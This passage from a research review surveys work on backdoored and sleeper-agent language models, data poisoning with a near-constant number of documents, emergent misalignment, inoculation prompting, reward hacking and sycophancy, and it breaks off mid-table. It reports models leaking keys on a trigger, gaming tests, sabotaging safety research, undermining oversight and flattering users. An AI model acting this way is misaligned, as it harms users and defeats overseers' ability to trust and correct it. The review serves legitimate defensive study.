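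Late correction is harder to verify because backdoors can return. A developer who tested the model when the backdoor didn't appear would conclude that it was gone, but a few hundred more training steps could bring it back. The replication weakens the claim that safety training can't remove backdoors, but it gives more reason to think that developers can't predict whether it will.

### Ordinary training of coding agents

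Developers often build agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) by further training a model that someone else released. If that model has a backdoor, this training might erase it by accident. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that fix software. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code.

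The researchers fine-tuned three backdoored models on records of successfully completed tasks, none of which contained the trigger. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for resolving software issues. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which the agent tried to send the file.

| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
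|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose therefore removed most of the unwanted behavior, as a deliberate correction would aim to do. It worked better than HHH training did on most of the Llama sleeper agents. But an agent that leaks passwords in 7% of triggered cases is still dangerous, and an attacker who can place the trigger can try repeatedly. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not to zero.

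Reinforcement learning barely changed the remaining backdoor behavior. In a second set of tests, where the trigger appeared as early in the task as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That is a difference of six cases in 100 tests, so it could be chance. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise in one of their code models after reinforcement learning, and considered chance and better coding ability as possible explanations.

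The largest model had a more visible problem. It resolved 33.7% of a standard set of software issues before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor, and 6.7% afterward. A developer who knew the original score would have had good reason to reject the altered model. Also, nobody had tried to make the backdoors in the table durable, and the researchers show that a determined attacker can make more durable ones.

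### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

Correction is much simpler when the developer knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a precise version of the goal. Let $x$ be a prompt, $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger added, $\theta$ the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the corrected weights. The corrected model should satisfy

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),$$

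which means that it answers a prompt with the trigger as the old model would have answered the prompt without it. Like the goal that Ren and colleagues set for unlearning, this one covers only outputs.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, show how little training this can take. They used six models from three families and gave most of them eight backdoors, each with a different effect: switching the text to French or German, making it positive or negative, putting it in capitals or lower case, or producing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the normal continuation.

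Inserting the backdoors took 50 training steps, and removing one took at most 20. Training control models for 20 steps on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so removal depended on including the trigger in the training text. When the trigger is known, late correction can be quick and effective, at least as measured by the model's outputs. The researchers did not measure how quickly the removed backdoors could be relearned.

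### Using a known backdoor to clear unknown ones

Removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others that did not appear in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalization. Removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant and stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

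Bouger and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing what each correction changes inside the model. For a correction $i$, let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change it causes in the activations of component $\ell$ when the prompt contains a given trigger. The distance between two corrections $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

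A small distance means both corrections change the same components by similar amounts. A backdoor usually stayed active until the distance from its own direct removal fell below a threshold, then failed abruptly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance and the backdoor's remaining success averaged between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 would mean the two always rise together. The measure is better at describing when the effect spreads than at explaining why, and some correlation is unavoidable because a model that still responds to a trigger must differ internally from one that doesn't.

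The effect also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. The Gaperon models had learned their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and the researchers added others afterward. Removing either language backdoor disabled the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor added later. A backdoor learned during pretraining may therefore still be removable later.

These results suggest a defense for developers who don't know whether their model has a backdoor. They could plant one of their own and then remove it, hoping this also removes any others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same two steps. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in their evidence. All their triggers were three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general, and the defense might not work against an attacker's trigger that looks quite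 different.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the defense with more varied triggers. The agents, based on Qwen3-8B, used tools for tasks such as banking and managing files. The triggers included the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The harmful actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. For each of 115 pairs of backdoors, the researchers installed one, fine-tuned the model to add the other, and checked what happened to the first.

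Adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. The researchers then removed the second backdoor from 40 of the models, using one of two methods. When they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 models. When they trained it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. The more effective method lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, much less than pirate training did.

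The method also worked fairly well on agents with several backdoors. When the researchers removed one they knew about, the success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. That would be a good result for a routine precaution, but in the other eight cases a developer would still have a working backdoor and no way of knowing it. Huang and colleagues tested only one model on one set of simulated tasks, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

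They also examined a corrected agent with a tool that estimates which words each layer's activations steer the model toward. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor still ranked among the top ten at some intermediate layers. Without a relearning test, it is unclear whether this trace would make the backdoor easy to reactivate.

### Finding a backdoor

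A backdoor is much easier to remove when its trigger is known, so it matters a lot whether developers can find the trigger. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a very simple probe could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave.

1. Write a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and pair it with the answers "yes" and "no".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token, in a layer near the middle.
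3. Subtract the activations for the safe answer from those for the dangerous one. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations point in that direction. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behavior. The researchers measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 50%, and the probe scored above 99%. It worked for both backdoors and for different ways of inserting them. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, as expected.

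Other checks were less reassuring. Probes built from questions that had a clear right answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Many directions seem to have worked because the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was one of the largest patterns in the activations. The researchers warn that their way of inserting the backdoor may have created this pattern. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have a pattern this easy to find.

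Even a very accurate probe has limited use before release, because it can flag a prompt that contains the trigger but can't identify the trigger until someone uses it. Triggers are also rare. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged one safe prompt in a thousand, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every real one. Still, a developer who investigated the alarms could learn the trigger and then train the model to ignore it.

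Another method looks for the trigger directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a sleeper agent that another team had built from Llama-2-7B, with the deployment tag as its trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character, which resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor either.

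Investigators can use near misses like these to decide where to search. But training on near misses may not correct the model well, because Hubinger and colleagues used them in adversarial training and their models learned to distinguish them from the real trigger. Triggers can also arise without anyone choosing a phrase, since a model fine-tuned on bad examples may misbehave whenever a prompt resembles those examples.

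### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers would avoid these problems if they could keep the poisoned documents out of training. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, attacks on larger models would require impossibly many documents, because larger models train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption was wrong for at least some backdoors. They pretrained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed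 with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, so developers can't rely on clean data to dilute the poisoned examples.

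This makes screening harder than it was for dangerous knowledge. A filter that misses a small share of the pages on virology still leaves the model knowing much less virology, but one that misses a few hundred poisoned pages may not prevent the backdoor at all. The developer also doesn't know what the poisoned pages contain. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a backdoor that makes the model insert a subtle security hole could come from pages that look like ordinary code.

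Screening may still help when the developer can guess what to look for. If a filter caught 98% of poisoned documents, as the *Deep Ignorance* keyword filter did with hazardous biology documents in one test, only 5 out of 250 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. The attacker would have to plant about 50 times as many documents to get the same number through, and a larger batch might be easier to notice. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that poisoning somewhat favors defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. That advantage depends on defenders being able to recognize the poisoning.

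Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that developers normally apply before release. When they continued pretraining some poisoned models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, a backdoor that switched the language from English to German slowly weakened. They also tested only simple behaviors, and it is still unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated one, or for a much larger model.

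The effects of some poisoned data fade in later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that hid biased comments in public discussions to make models favor one name over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, comments making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favored name from 55.3% to 73.9%. After fine-tuning on instructions, that model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models were easier to correct, which is the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. One possible reason is that this bias appears without a trigger, so ordinary training examples can bring it out and change it.

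## Broad misalignment from narrow bad data

Bad training data can have broad effects even without a planted trigger. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't warn the user about it. They adapted the examples from the Sleeper Agents experiments but left out the year trigger. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behavior.

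Betley and colleagues used two other datasets to narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the insecure answers paired with requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The team suggested that such a request explains the bad code without any malice, so training on it does not teach the model to be malicious.

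Filtering is a poor defense here because the training data contains none of the alarming behavior that the model later shows. A filter for extremist text would pass all 6,000 examples. To prevent the problem, a developer would have to realize that training on faulty code can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

### Repair with a few good examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so it can't simply be the result of fine-tuning wearing safety training away.

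Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad code or bad advice strengthens the malicious ones, which also behave badly in other ways.

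If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a character the model had already learned, a little good data might be enough to weaken it again. The researchers took GPT-4o after its training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples, 2% as many as the insecure ones, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% on a set of 44 test prompts, and that figure came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

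The repair was less complete in a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviors had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects without fully undoing what the model had learned about code.

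*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports the optimistic result on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers paired 12 kinds of misalignment training with 12 kinds of corrective training. After most combinations, the models showed little misalignment on a standard test, whether or not the corrective data resembled the bad data.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that a corrected model's apparent immunity to renewed misalignment came from a difference in length between the safe and risky answers in its training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than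 the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round did misalign the model again. The evidence on the speed of repair is less clear. The researchers write that rapid realignment largely disappeared with matched lengths, but the caption to their plotted results still describes quick realignment.

### Good examples after the bad ones

These repairs passed tests that looked nothing like the bad training data. Betley's experiments had already shown that this resemblance affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. According to Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt suggested a coding task. Conditional misalignment is misalignment that ordinary tests miss and that appears when a prompt resembles the bad data.

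Dubiński and colleagues tested whether late correction removes this part too. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) examples. They then asked it eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string (text inside code).

After training on 10,000 HHH examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. With the formatting instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, collected from three trained models that each answered every question 100 times. The questions are meant to invite misaligned answers, so the rate in everyday coding would probably be lower.

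GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, as did GPT-4o when the good examples came from the Alpaca dataset instead. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some conditional misalignment remained even after training on about 43,000 HHH examples.

### Good examples mixed with the bad

Developers are more likely to let a few bad examples slip into a large set of good ones than to train on purely bad data, and adding good data is one proposed defense. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of 6,000 examples. On ordinary questions, misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. These figures may not be safe limits, because the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model still passed the behavioral test.

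Dubiński and colleagues found the misbehavior that this signal seemed to predict. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and HHH conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. When they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate for a mixture with 20% insecure code was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in this format.

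Code and conversation look so different that the model could easily learn to treat them differently. To test a subtler distinction, the researchers made a dataset of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a question asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 was somewhat misaligned on ordinary questions too.

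### Why late correction did better than mixing

Mixing good data into the bad is a form of prevention, because the model sees the good examples when it would otherwise learn the misbehavior, while HHH training afterward is correction. Both experiments used the same data sources and the same test, so comparing them comes unusually close to isolating the effect of timing. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

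| When the model saw the good data | Insecure code as a share of all examples | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed in | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed in | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Afterward (10,000 examples) | About 38% | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Late correction left far less misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if prevention always worked better. Differences in the amount of data don't easily explain the gap. The model corrected late had about 1.7 good examples for each bad one, while the 20% mixture had four. The late correction may still have used more good examples overall. If the mixture had 6,000 examples, for instance, only 4,800 were good.

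The order of training probably matters more. Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can reduce its training error on bad data by behaving worse in general or only in certain contexts. When good and bad data are mixed, the good examples penalize the general change, but the insecure code rewards the change in coding contexts until training ends. When the good data comes last, training no longer rewards the bad behavior.

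Leaving the insecure code out would still be better than either method. In a related test, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed near-zero misalignment, with or without a cue from the bad training data. Excluding the bad data prevents misalignment better than diluting it, so the comparison of the two methods is evidence against a rule that any early measure beats any late one. The comparison also covers only how the models answer, not how quickly they would relearn the behavior.

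### Defenses during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't always exclude bad data, because the customer supplies it and it may look harmless. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested four defenses a company could apply during fine-tuning. The first penalizes the model when its predictions diverge from those of a safe reference model, and the second penalizes changes in its internal features. The third steers the model's activations. The fourth mixes general instruction examples into the customer's data.

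A useful defense has to block broad misalignment while still letting the customer teach the model a new task. Inserting general examples into the training data did this best overall, provided that the company chose them well. The best examples were ones that an aligned model predicts much better than a misaligned model does, presumably because they give the strongest signal against the misaligned character.

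Dubiński and colleagues point out that this defense is also a form of data mixing, so it could leave misalignment that appears only when prompts contain cues from the customer's data. A company that relied on it would need to test each customized model with prompts that resemble the customer's examples. The company can see those examples, which gives it an advantage over most testers.

### Inoculation prompting

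Another defense changes the prompts in the training data and leaves the bad answers as they are. Ordinary fine-tuning raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log probability of the bad answer $y$ to the request $x$. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction $p$ that asks for or permits the bad behavior, so training raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p, x)$$

instead. People then use the model without $p$. If $p$ already makes the bad answer likely, training has little left to teach, and the model has less reason to become malicious in general. An instruction that made the behavior unlikely would leave more for the model to learn.

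Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well on ordinary tests, where the prompt contained no such instruction, but several harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought out misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

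In a stranger case, researchers trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Inoculating them by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most of the models. But when the researchers put the instruction back after training, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler in nearly all their answers. The same instruction lowered the rate to zero in the models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back in the inoculated models.

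A more specific instruction, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might have, produced narrower triggers. Afterward, only that instruction and close paraphrases made the model answer as Hitler again, and the instruction itself did so 90% of the time. The wording therefore affects how easily someone could trigger the behavior by accident.

Training on insecure code requested for teaching, which had seemed safe in Betley's experiment, also left a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped ordinary questions in a similar classroom request, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

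### Training on a model's own answers

The experiments above used off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it did not write. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, with the model learning from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two using 6,000 trivia questions with confident but false answers, written by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B. The inoculation prompt told the model to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. The researchers removed every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that GPT-4.1 would still have something to learn from its own writing.

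After on-policy training, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite instructions. But under the original inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after off-policy training. The prompt had brought out almost no misalignment before training, so the model learned this response during training. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

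Adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the effect further. After ordinary off-policy training, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of questions under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning about why the prompt called for a false answer. Part of the improvement may come from the format, because training on answers with the reasoning removed but its empty tags left in place also lowered the rate, to 6.3%.

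Developers who use inoculation at least know one trigger, because they wrote it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaces some of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones, which reduced the bad behavior under that prompt in every setup tested. This method resembles removing a backdoor with a known trigger, except that the developer does it during the original training.

Finding the other triggers is harder. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to bring back the behavior when they produce activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will do so. A developer could use the similarity in activations to rank possible triggers before testing them.

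### How much of the effect comes from a changed prompt

Inoculation uses a training prompt that both permits the bad behavior and differs from the prompt used in testing. A model might link what it learned to any fixed phrase in the training prompts, whatever the phrase means, and so show less of it when the phrase is missing.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with irrelevant phrases, such as a fact about honey or the planet Venus. In several of their seven setups, these phrases also suppressed the unwanted behavior, sometimes as well as inoculation did. For models trained on insecure code, just using a different neutral system prompt in testing than in training reduced the misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behavior too, such as answering in French.

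They then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which made it harder for the model to rely on a fixed phrase. The wanted behavior usually recovered, but the unwanted behavior often did too. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the benefit of inoculation. This experiment can't show exactly how much of the benefit came from the fixed phrase, because rewording may also weaken inoculation's genuine effect.

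Riché and Warncke still believe that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well, because it suppresses the unwanted behavior more than other behavior. Their evidence comes from fairly weak models, with one training run per condition. The results nonetheless explain why inoculated models are so sensitive to prompts. If part of the method's success comes from tying the behavior to a phrase, a similar phrase in the prompt should bring the behavior back.

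Researchers can also make the reverse error of blaming inoculation for triggers that work without it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests an alternative that uses add-on weights, notes that some prompts bring out bad behavior even in models trained only on safe data. Anthropic has also reported that more passes through the training data sometimes weaken inoculation, and that it is hard to predict which instruction will work best.

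### Reward hacking in production training

Insecure code and false trivia are artificial examples, but a developer's own rewards can also lead to bad behavior. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program stop before its tests run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to do this on coding tasks in a production reinforcement learning setup. The models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals, although training rewarded them only for passing tests.

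Anthropic's researchers then applied a standard late correction, reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. An agentic task is a much more ordinary cue than a request for a Python string. Companies sell such models to do this kind of work, so the correction failed where mistakes can do the most damage.

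Inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train its Claude models. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they didn't measure what would happen if a later prompt resembled it. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added a permissive prompt to finished records of hacking and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment still appeared, especially on agent tasks. This fits the difference between on-policy and off-policy training in the trivia experiment. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation may also work better for reward hacking than for insecure code or a Nazi persona because models associate reward hacking less strongly with malice.

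Preventing the hacking itself should avoid the problem. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in an independent replication with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat. A second version of the tasks blocked the known cheats. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two workplace scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

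Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Blocking the cheats and inoculation both reduced this misalignment, and the inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But blocking the cheats prevents both the cheating and the resulting misalignment, while inoculation at best prevents only the misalignment, because inoculated models still cheat on the programming problems. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

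Developers can block only the cheats they find. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it found. It has since added tests for those behaviors, and says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning is becoming harder.

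### Changing the lesson in advance

Inoculation prompts have to be present during the bad training. Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model beforehand, so that it could go through bad training safely without further intervention. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training tasks. They trained the model on these documents before training it on the hackable tasks.

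The documents appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favorably, kept to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents. It also learned to cheat faster, probably because the documents described the cheats.

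This early measure may have failed because it was partly a late correction. The model already associated reward hacking with bad behavior, and the documents had to override that association. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with ethical views previously unconnected to it, the model adopted those views after learning to cheat. Creating a new association was easier than replacing an old one, which is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' Fresh Start Hypothesis. The experiment covers one model and one set of documents on reward hacking, so the difference could be smaller with other material.

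Reinforcement learning on good traits may protect a model better than training it on documents does. OpenAI reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction made models harder to push toward harmful behavior with later fine-tuning. The good behavior also spread to tests unrelated to the training tasks, much as bad behavior does in emergent misalignment.

### Links between behaviors

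Documents can also create associations that nobody intended. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) study cases where training a model to show one behavior brings out another. They invented characters who each have two unrelated habits. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained two open models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text.

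After this training, the models showed neither habit in tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs that showed only one of the habits, such as the rubber-duck style. The other habit then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and character. It never appeared in models that were fine-tuned the same way but had not been trained on the documents, and it was rare after fine-tuning on similar but different habits. A developer who fine-tuned a model to explain science in the rubber-duck style could end up with a model that also tells users to let their friendships drift away.

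The links can also form chains. When the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led one model to recommend whisky in 64% of its answers. No document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and whisky, so someone who inspected the documents one at a time would not have found the connection.

Hahm and colleagues broke the links in advance by applying negative preference optimization, the unlearning method described earlier, to 1,000 examples of the unwanted habit. Later fine-tuning still taught the wanted habit, but the unwanted one appeared in 0% of answers for all three characters. They call this a proof of principle because they already knew which habit to unlearn. A developer without that knowledge would have had no reason to choose that habit, since the model had never shown it.

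Looking for such links with prompts takes fewer resources than repeated fine-tuning. When the researchers told a model to adopt the harmless habit, the linked one appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. Before training a model on a planned behavior, a developer could therefore prompt the model to adopt it and check the answers for unexpected behavior.

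## Sycophancy

Most of the misbehavior described so far came from data that researchers made bad on purpose. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm even their mistaken beliefs, also appears in commercial models whose developers tried to avoid it. A sycophantic model may praise a poor plan or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

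### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier that week,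 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's update did well in automated tests of its behavior, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, since they may have had the same preference for being agreed with as the users whose ratings were used to train the model.

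OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The new instructions were a late attempt to suppress the sycophancy, and they left the model's weights as sycophantic as before. The rollback restored an older version instead of correcting the faulty one. The older weights had never gone through the bad training, so no trace of the update could remain. The rollback also discarded the update's improvements and brought back whatever sycophancy the older version already had. To reduce that, OpenAI still planned to change its training methods, system prompts and use of feedback.

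A developer can roll back a sycophantic model only if it has kept an earlier version without the behavior, and whether such a version exists depends on when in training sycophancy appears. The developer must also control every copy of the sycophantic version, which rules out rollback for open-weight models that people have downloaded.

### Where sycophancy enters

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. Raters, and the models that learn to predict their preferences, often favor well-written answers that agree with the user, so training on their choices can reward agreement with false beliefs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have often repeated this explanation without testing models from before preference training.

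They tested three families of small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They used three tests.

- Pushback. The model answers math and medical questions, and a simulated user then disputes its answers. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- Opinion. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree about 50% of the time.
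- Advice. People ask for personal advice, and some of them describe conduct that an online forum had already judged to be wrong. The score combines how often the model validates the person, avoids direct guidance and accepts a questionable premise.

The table gives the scores as percentages. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
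|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
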